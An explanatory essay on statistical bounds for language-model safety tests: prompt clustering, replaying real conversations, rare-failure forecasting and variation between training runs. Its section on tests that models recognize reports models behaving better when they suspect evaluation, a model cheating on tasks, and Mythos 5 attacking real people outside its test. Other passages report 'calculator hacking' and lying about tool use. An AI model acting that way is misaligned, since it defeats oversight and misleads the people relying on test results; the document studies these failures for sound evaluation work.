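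Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions, and for most benchmarks that population is imaginary. Miller describes the questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, but usually experts wrote them and nobody sampled them from anything. The super-population is then whatever else those experts might have written under the same instructions. Even the experts may struggle to judge its difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult each question was for the 22 models.

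### Related questions

Benchmark questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. The passage then acts like a batch and the questions like its specimens. Miller's standard error for this case adds a term for pairs of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

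SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If all questions in a group always get the same score, each group counts as one observation.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The values in the last two columns of the table were calculated from these results with the composites handbook's planning rule, assuming groups of equal size.

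| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Implied correlation within groups | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 | about 700 |

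DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is about a third of RACE-H's. Its correlation of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 that the handbook suggests for planning composite tests.

The same calculation gives the sample size for Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For a claim about those 150 topics, the topics are a fixed effect and the sample size is 1,350. For a claim about political topics in general, the sample is equivalent to between 150 and 1,350 independent pairs, depending on how similar the results are within a topic. With the correlation found for MGSM, it would be equivalent to about 420. If every pair passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.2% with 1,350 independent pairs and 2.0% with 150.

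Some prompts belong to two groups at once, such as the jailbreak prompts that combined a harmful request with an attack template in the study of 150 models. A tester who groups them only by request will miss what prompts with the same template have in common, so the standard error will be too small for a claim about new templates.

Small tests cause a separate problem, even when the questions are independent. Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals based on the theorem are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 2% will pass all 50 prompts in a test 36% of the time, and the usual formula then gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero.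 Mostly for this reason, the formula's 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. The exact method from the opening example gives an upper bound of 5.8% after 50 passes. Clustered standard errors have the same weakness when there are few groups, however many questions each group contains.

### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists have argued about the same mistake, which Herbert Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 critique of language research. Experimenters would show a list of words to a group of participants and measure, for example, how quickly they recognized each word. The statistical tests accounted for the choice of participants but not the choice of words, yet the experimenters drew conclusions about all nouns or all verbs.

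Suppose that nouns and verbs take equally long to read on average, but that individual words differ with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The averages for ten random nouns and ten random verbs will typically differ by 40 × √(2/10), or about 18 milliseconds. With enough participants, this gap could be highly statistically significant. It would be real for those twenty words, but another twenty might reverse it. Adding participants cannot fix this, just as collecting more answers to the same prompts cannot show how a model would do on other prompts.

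Clark's remedy was to treat both participants and words as random effects. One convenient version uses two F ratios, each comparing the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. F₁ allows for variation between participants and F₂ for variation between words. They combine into

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If both ratios are 6, each is well above the usual critical value of about 4, but min F′ is only 3. The result may generalize to new participants with the same words, or to new words with the same participants, without generalizing to both at once.

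One reply to Clark was that some sets of items are the whole population of interest. A study of the ten digits or of English personal pronouns can include every one of them, so there are no others to generalize to. Similarly, if a law lists controlled chemicals and a developer tests a language model on requests for every one, the chemicals are a fixed effect. The wording of the requests is still a random effect, because users can ask about a chemical in endless ways.

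Critics also objected that experimenters choose words by hand, for instance to match them in length, rather than at random. The same is true of most benchmarks. Choosing items by hand weakens the case for any exact confidence level, but it doesn't justify leaving out the variation between items, which assumes that new items would behave exactly like the old ones.

### Test prompts and users' prompts

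Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy applies only to prompts like those in the test, and few tests use a random sample of real prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the usual mix as handwritten prompts, model-generated prompts, and real prompts that testers pick because they are difficult or dangerous. Such prompts are good for finding failures, but the share on which a model fails is weak evidence of its failure rate in use.

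Williams and colleagues did this work at OpenAI, which has a set of this kind called Challenging Prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They checked how well it predicted changes between successive models. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, which is about what chance would give.

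The way people use a model also changes over time. New features attract new tasks, and the school year and the news affect what people ask. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehavior rates while one model was in service. For the typical category, rates varied more during that time than they changed when the next model replaced that one. Some of the variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product, so the figures do not isolate the effect of changing prompts.

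### Prompts that attackers search for

A bound on an average failure rate assumes that prompts arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for a prompt that works and then keeps using it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 reliably defeats a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing them all, and ordinary users will rarely send one. An attacker who tries 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of finding one, and can then post it online for thousands of others to copy. Such prompts could then rise a hundredfold as a share of all prompts sent, without any change to the model.

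A tolerance bound has the same limitation. It might show that a model handles at least 90% of prompts safely, but the attacker is interested in the rest.

A tester making a claim about attacks could treat attackers as the population. If 29 independent attackers each spend ten hours trying to defeat the model and all fail, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of such attackers would fail in ten hours. This uses the same arithmetic as the B-basis value from 29 specimens. But the claim covers only attackers with similar skill and time. Real attackers also learn from one another, so one success makes the next more likely.

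### Tests that the model recognizes

A tester could copy the topics and wording of real prompts and still get unrepresentative results if the model detects the test and behaves differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

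To see what follows from the 96%, let w be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it does, and f₀ its failure rate when it does not. Then

overall failure rate = w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₀

The same formula gives the failure rate in use, with a different value of w. Suppose that f₁ is 0.1%, f₀ is 1%, and the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real conversations. The failure rate would then be 0.14% in the test and 0.96% in use, seven times as high. If f₁ and f₀ were equal, the two rates would be the same.

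The 96% is the value of w for one test, so the test contained very few runs without visible suspicion and provides little evidence about f₀. It does not measure how often the model has the same thought in real use, or whether the thought changes what the model does. Considering the possibility of a test is also weaker than concluding that there is one. The figure therefore cannot show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use than in the test. A developer who wants to apply the test's bound to real use has to show separately that suspicion does not change the model's behavior, or that it is just as common in use.

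Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behavior. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Whether suspicion changes behavior seems to depend on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and few tests tell models so plainly that they are being tested. But only that line changed, so the drop for Fable 5.2 is better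 evidence of an effect on behavior than a count of suspicious thoughts would be.

If suspicion makes a model more careful, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior in use, but bad behavior in a test is still evidence of a problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its assigned test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

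### Replaying real conversations

One answer to these problems is to test with real prompts. Williams and colleagues sample messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies for misbehavior, and the share that contain it is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

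OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

The forecasts had a smaller advantage over simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, they were closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 misbehavior categories but no more accurate overall. They did better on larger changes, which mattered more, and were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

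The researchers also measured how much the change in prompts contributed to the errors. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, and then messages from its own conversations after release. The resulting rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The worst case was "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2.

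A developer could use the factor of 2.5 as a rough allowance for changing prompts, so that a bound of 0.3% from last season's conversations becomes 0.75% for next season's. But the factor comes from one pair of models and a sample of OpenAI's traffic that left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

Older prompts can be much less representative. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. 95% of the forecast rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it has few of the situations where those failures occur.

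Replaying conversations does not help with very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Attackers may also send prompts that appear in no earlier conversation.

### Forecasting rare failures from test queries

A model with no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If it is widely used, it may receive a million prompts a day, and at that rate it would fail 3,000 times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that both get a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a thousand,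 and this difference helps predict the elicitation probabilities in a larger set of queries.

Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values leads to an approximately straight line for large n:

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d·log n

The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000, that factor is two thirds. The line then predicts that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 1.7%. The developer therefore learns that serious failures are likely at large scale without having seen one.

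Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are best estimates without a confidence level, and the researchers suggest adding measures of uncertainty in future work.

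The method extends a test's results to more queries of the same kind, but not to other kinds. In the experiments, a language model generated all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so test queries and later ones were exchangeable by design. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of queries, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Testers can also use an optimization program to search directly for the worst prompt, but it may find prompts that nobody would send or miss a kind of attack that its designers did not include.

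### Prompts as batches

A prompt shifts all the answers to it together, much as a batch of composite shifts all the panels made from it. Topics, passages and attack templates add a further level, because each shifts all the prompts that share it. These shifts depend partly on the model, since prompts that defeat one training run may not defeat another.

Testers can obtain thousands of prompts, so they can estimate the variation between prompts far better than the variation between training runs. But they may have only a few groups of prompts. For example, 10,000 prompts built from five attack templates are a sample of only five templates.

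Prompts are usually a random effect because future use nearly always involves new ones. The exceptions are products that send the model a fixed list of questions, or a fixed instruction with a new document each time. In the second case, the instruction is a fixed effect and the documents are a random effect.

The stability condition is the hardest for prompts to meet. Prompts in use change with the seasons and the product, and in response to the model, because attackers keep using the prompts that work. A composite specimen, by contrast, breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is searching for its weakest point, and it cannot detect the testing machine. Composite manufacturers still keep testing new material after they have a basis value. Developers can similarly grade a random sample of current conversations at regular intervals, which would show when the old prompts no longer represent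 the new ones.

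## Computing a bound when runs, prompts and answers all vary

Training runs, prompts and repeated answers each add variation to a test result, so a bound that covers new runs or new prompts has to combine several variances. The composites handbook's formulas combine the variance between batches with the variance within them, but they assume a data layout that language model tests may not have.

### Nested specimens and crossed prompts

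Each specimen comes from a single batch, so statisticians say specimens are nested in batches. But a tester can send the same 1,000 prompts to every training run, which gives a complete grid of results with a row for each run and a column for each prompt. In this design, runs and prompts are crossed. Answers are still nested, because each one belongs to a single run and a single prompt.

For crossed data, the score of answer s from run r to prompt q is a sum of five parts:

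y(r, q, s) = μ + a(r) + t(q) + d(r, q) + e(r, q, s)

The constant μ is the recipe's average over all runs and prompts. As before, a(r) is the run's shift on every prompt. The term t(q) is a shift that the prompt causes in every run, and d(r, q), the part peculiar to one run on one prompt, is called the interaction. The last term is the difference between one answer and that run's average answer to the prompt. These four terms have variances σr², σp², σrp² and σe². If a tester averages the scores from R runs, P prompts and S answers per prompt from each run, the variance of the average is

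σr²/R + σp²/P + σrp²/(RP) + σe²/(RPS)

The formula divides each variance by the number of independent draws of that term. A test of one run contains a single draw of a(r), so sending more prompts does not reduce the contribution of σr². The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If many of them share a topic or an attack template, P overstates the number of independent draws.

### One test and three standard errors

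Suppose a tester sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts to one model, collects five answers to each, and finds that the model complies 28% of the time. Suppose also that the standard deviations are 3 percentage points between runs, 30 between prompts, 15 for the interaction between runs and prompts, and 30 between answers to the same prompt. These numbers are invented. The same 5,000 answers support three different bounds.

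| What the claim covers | Terms that count | Standard error (points) | Upper 95% bound on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| These weights and these prompts | σe² | 0.42 | 28.7% |
| These weights and new prompts | σe², σp², σrp² | 1.14 | 29.9% |
| New runs and new prompts | all four | 3.21 | 33.3% |

In the first row, the run and the prompts are both fixed effects, so only the sampled answers vary. In the second row, the prompts are a random effect. Prompts differ in how hard they are in general and in how hard they are for this model in particular, so the variance includes both σp² and σrp². In the third row, the run is also a random effect, so the bound applies to the recipe's average over all its possible runs.

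More testing of the same model hardly improves the third bound. With ten times as many prompts, its standard error falls only from 3.21 to 3.02, and no number of prompts can bring it below 3. At 145 prompts, the run already contributes as much variance as everything else combined. Testing five runs on the original 1,000 prompts lowers the standard error to 1.67. If each run answers each prompt only once, which keeps the total at 5,000 answers, the standard error is 1.71.

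Giving each of the five runs its own 1,000 prompts, as in the handbook's nested layout, would measure the recipe's average more precisely. The test would cover 5,000 prompts, and the standard error would fall further, to 1.44. But separate prompts would make it harder to measure how much runs vary, since a low score could come from a run's prompts rather than its weights. The measurement error in the difference between two runs is 1.6 points with separate prompts and 0.9 with shared ones.

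### Estimating the variation between runs

To estimate σr², the tester calculates each run's average score and then the variance V of those averages. All the runs faced the same prompts, so the term t(q) cancels from any comparison between them. On average,

V = σr² + σrp²/P + σe²/(PS)

In the example, the last two terms add only 0.4 to a σr² of 9, so nearly all the variation among run averages comes from real differences between runs. Subtracting the two terms from the observed variance of the run averages gives an estimate of σr².

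With one run, V is undefined. The tester can still calculate how much scores vary between prompts and between answers, but could not tell from those results that a term is missing. The table gives a bound of 33.3% only because the example supplied a value for σr. If the true value were 6 points, the standard error would be 6.1 and the bound would be 38.0%.

A similar gap appears when the tester collects one answer per prompt, because the interaction can't then be separated from the variation among answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks graded by a language model, warns that the noise floor can't be computed from one measurement per cell, and uses three. This matters little for a bound on new prompts, since with one answer per prompt the formula divides both variances by the same number. It matters for the first row of the table, which needs σe² alone.

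### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed their Multi-Bootstrap for this kind of grid. A bootstrap draws new samples from the data already collected to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample.

1. Average any repeated answers in each cell. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, average over those as well, so that each row stands for one pretraining run.
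2. Draw R runs at random from the R tested runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw P prompts in the same way, independently of the runs.
4. Average the scores in the cells where the drawn runs and the drawn prompts meet, counting repeats.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the error in the original average. The method does not require scores to follow a bell curve or the tester to estimate the four variances separately.

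Drawing whole rows and whole columns is essential. If a program drew the 25,000 answers of the five-run example one at a time, as though they were independent, it would report a standard error of about 0.29 points instead of the correct 1.67. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes the same row-and-column scheme for data tables in general and shows that this naive bootstrap underestimates the variance.

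The row-and-column scheme is approximate. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the statistician Peter McCullagh proved that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed random effects, and that drawing rows and columns independently gives a variance that is slightly too large. This happens because the scheme counts the interaction and the answer noise about three times. With few runs, a second error lowers the estimate, because redrawing from R runs reproduces on average only (R − 1)/R of the variance between them, which is two thirds for three runs. In the five-run example the two errors nearly cancel, and the scheme gives an average variance of 2.55, compared with a true variance of 2.78.

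Sellam and colleagues' proof for their method assumes that the numbers of runs and prompts grow together, so it offers little assurance for three runs and 10,000 prompts. With one run, every draw selects the same row, and the method gives a bound for that model only. The method also doesn't work when the tester finds no failures, because every redrawn average is then zero. For 1,000 acceptable answers out of 1,000, the tester still needs the exact calculation that gave 0.3%.

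Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender stereotypes in BERT. They measured how closely a model's reading of pronouns followed the share of women in each of 60 occupations. Across 25 pretraining runs, the correlation averaged 0.42 and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each model further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, which lowered the average to 0.26. The correlations before and after this training overlapped, but the reduction was clear (p = 0.001) because each treated model could be compared with the model it started from. In such a paired design, the program draws the same runs and occupations for both sets of models, so any shift that a run produces in both cancels out.

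For a second, unpaired comparison, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more models from scratch on the swapped text. These models had a slightly lower average correlation, 0.19. They calculated the p-value for this improvement in three ways.

| What the program redraws | What the claim covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | New runs, the same 60 occupations | 0.005 |
| Occupations | The same runs, new occupations | 0.053 |
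| Both | New runs and new occupations | 0.132 |

A researcher who treated the occupations as fixed would report a significant improvement, but could not report one that extends to other occupations. Sellam and colleagues use the comparison to show that ignoring either source of variation can lead to overconfident conclusions.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has a general framework for these calculations. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the question, the marker and the day. Classical test theory treats everything except the student as a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error into components, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, so that a tester can see how much each source contributes. The tester first estimates the components from crossed data, then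 puts them into a variance formula to predict the error of untried designs. This second step is called a decision study, and the comparison of ten times the prompts with five times the runs was a small one.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) applied the theory to 16 language models that rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students learned, and divided the error among transcripts, rating criteria, models and prompting strategies. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models largely shared the rest. Averaging reduces an error only if it varies across the cases averaged, and combining the models' ratings made the match with student learning worse.

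The same limit applies to the judges that grade the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats the AI system as the thing being measured and includes a variance for judges that favor some systems over others. Only adding judges, not test items, reduces that variance. In the grid of runs and prompts, a single automatic judge usually grades every cell, so the formula has no term for its mistakes. A judge that mistakes partial compliance for refusal would shift every average, and the bound would be wrong even with a hundred runs.

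*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components, which shrink with averaging, from fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method, whose effects do not. It recommends repeating the analysis under other choices or, failing that, reporting how sensitive the result is to them.

### The recipe's average and the next run

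All the standard errors so far concern an average. A researcher comparing two recipes needs a bound on μ, but someone planning to release the next run wants to know how high that particular run's compliance rate might be. That depends on σr even when μ is known exactly.

If runs follow a bell curve, 90% of them have compliance rates below μ + 1.282σr. With σr known to be 3 points, that limit is 3.8 points above the average. The next table gives 95% upper bounds on both quantities, assuming the observed average stays at 28%.

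| Runs tested, with 1,000 prompts each | Bound on the recipe's average | Bound that covers 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| 20 | 29.9% | 33.8% |
| Unlimited | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Unlimited, with unlimited prompts | 28.0% | 31.8% |

With more data, the first bound approaches the average, while the second levels off at 31.8%, just as a B-basis value stays below the mean strength however many specimens an engineer tests. The difference is easy to overlook because the Multi-Bootstrap and most published standard errors describe the average.

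The table assumes that σr is known. If it is instead estimated from five runs whose averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the bound for 90% of runs uses the handbook's factor for five specimens, which is 3.407. The bound is then 28 + 3.407 × 3, or 38.2%, even before allowing for the choice of prompts.

### Three runs of a Greek fine-tuning recipe

Real data of this kind are scarce and usually come from very few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing data and training schedules, running most versions only once, before they repeated one version of a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters, using new seeds. The seed set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the training examples. The three models of this version answered the same 1,000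 test questions, always generating the most probable token, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any difference in data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain. This comparison invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The only accuracy effect they still defend came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

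The three scores have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.39. With three specimens, *Statistical Methods* gives a factor of 6.157 for a B-basis value:

73.8 − 6.157 × 4.39 = 46.7

If run scores follow a bell curve, the procedure gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs from this recipe would score above 47, which is 22 points below the lowest observed score. Other bounds computed from the same three numbers are just as far apart.

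| 95% lower bound | Score |
|---|---|
| Recipe's average | 66 |
| Score that 90% of runs exceed (B-basis) | 47 |
| Score that 99% of runs exceed (A-basis) | 27 |
| Score that 90% of runs exceed, by the handbook's small-sample method without a bell curve | 33 |

The B-basis value is so low because the spread is hard to estimate from three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation. The bound has to allow for the chance that the three runs happened to be unusually close together.

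All four bounds treat the 1,000 questions as fixed, so they do not cover a new set of questions. They also leave out variation between pretraining runs, because all three models started from the same pretrained weights, and they apply only to accuracy. The seed would have far less effect on a bound for the language or length of the reasoning, since the three models reasoned in Greek on essentially every question and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long.

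### Run scores with two peaks

The B-basis value of 47 also depends on the scores following a bell curve, which would take twenty or more runs to check by the handbook's standard. The three scores already give reason to doubt this, since two are almost the same and the third is far below them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3%.

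Suppose that a third of runs fail in this way and that the good runs all score close to 76. The chance that three random runs are all good is (2/3)³, or 30%. Their scores might be 76.2, 76.3 and 76.4, which would give a B-basis value of 75.7. A third of future runs would fall below that value, when at most a tenth should. The procedure would therefore set the bound too high about 30% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time. If the sample includes one failed run, the bound is too low instead, because the formula treats the gap between the two kinds of run as evidence of a long tail and puts the bound far below both. The handbook's small-sample alternative does not solve the problem, because it drops the bell curve but still assumes a smooth shape that two well-separated groups would violate.

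Experiments with many more seeds show that such groups exist. Pretraining a language model dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, imitated separate runs. They took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced part of its last layers with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

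When 5% of the training text was MMLU questions, most of the models scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the models' loss, which can take any value, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), so the split was not an artifact of marking answers right or wrong.

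A mean describes a population badly when its runs cluster around two different scores. If half the runs score 0% and half score 30%, the mean is 15%, which no run scores. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately predicting the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of the successful runs.

To bound the behavior of future runs, a developer can define a good run, for example one that gives the requested answer line at least 80% of the time, then count the good runs and bound their share. If two of three runs are good, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 14% of runs are good. This bound is weak, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution across runs. If the failure is easy to detect, the developer can discard failed runs and compute a basis value for the rest, which applies only to future runs that pass the same check.

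### What a developer with one large run can do

A developer whose largest model comes from a single pretraining run cannot estimate σr from that model. The developer can proceed in three ways, each with a drawback.

The developer can repeat the post-training alone. This takes far less compute than pretraining, and the Greek study shows it can reveal large differences. But every repeat inherits the same pretraining run. Suppose the σr² of 9 in the invented example splits 32 to 19 between pretraining and post-training, the ratio Chang and colleagues measured for average compliance. Five post-training runs from one pretrained model would then give an estimated standard error of about 1.3 points for the recipe's average, when the correct figure is about 2.7.

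The omission is larger for the pattern of failures across prompts. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on others. The prompts succeeded 99.4% as often on a second model from the same pretraining run, but 93.1% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe. A developer who saw only the first figure would conclude that a list of the worst prompts carries over to new models almost unchanged. Under the handbook's rule, extra panels can stand in for extra batches when the two vary about equally. Post-training runs do not meet that condition for refusals, but they are the right sample if every future version will start from the same pretrained model.

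One could also train many small models with the same recipe, measure how much they vary, and assume that the large model's runs vary as much. The handbook's two manufacturers did something comparable when they pooled their estimates of variance but kept separate averages. The refusal experiments provide some support for this approach. The correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.784 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.770 for 300 million and 0.814 for one billion, so disagreement between runs changed little over a nearly sevenfold range of size.

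Variation between runs can depend heavily on model size when a model is only just able to learn a skill. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, but 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture, all scored around or above the guessing level. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar when they tested whether Pythia models could continue a sequence that had begun to repeat. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

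A developer who measured the small models would overestimate how much the large ones vary on these tasks, although ten successes in ten large runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The developer can also underestimate the variation if a skill is too hard for every small model. The small models will then all fail and show almost no variation, while some runs of the large model may learn the skill and others may not. Zhao and colleagues saw two groups among their 1.5-billion-parameter models when the training text contained fewer MMLU questions. Larger models may therefore vary as much as small ones, but on harder tasks.

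Small runs are most useful when models of every size already show the behavior, such as refusing plainly harmful requests, and the developer measures several sizes and finds no trend. Even then, applying the result to the large model is an assumption. The developer can report the bound for several values of σr, so that a reader who distrusts the small models can see how much the bound depends on them. In the example, the upper bound on the recipe's average compliance is 29.9% if runs do not differ, 30.5% if σr is 1 point, 33.3% if it is 3, and 38.0% if it is 6.

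The developer can also limit the claim to the existing weights, which removes σr and, in the example, gives a bound of 29.9% for new prompts like those in the test. But this claim doesn't cover the next model, so it doesn't help someone decide today whether that model will be safe enough to justify training it.

That objection is less serious for a developer than for an aircraft designer. The designer has to choose the thickness of a wing panel before anyone has made the material, and strength tests destroy the specimens, so the designer needs a bound on future batches. A developer can test the finished model as many times as necessary before releasing it, without changing its weights. The developer needs a bound on future runs mainly for planning, or when a new version will be released without full testing.
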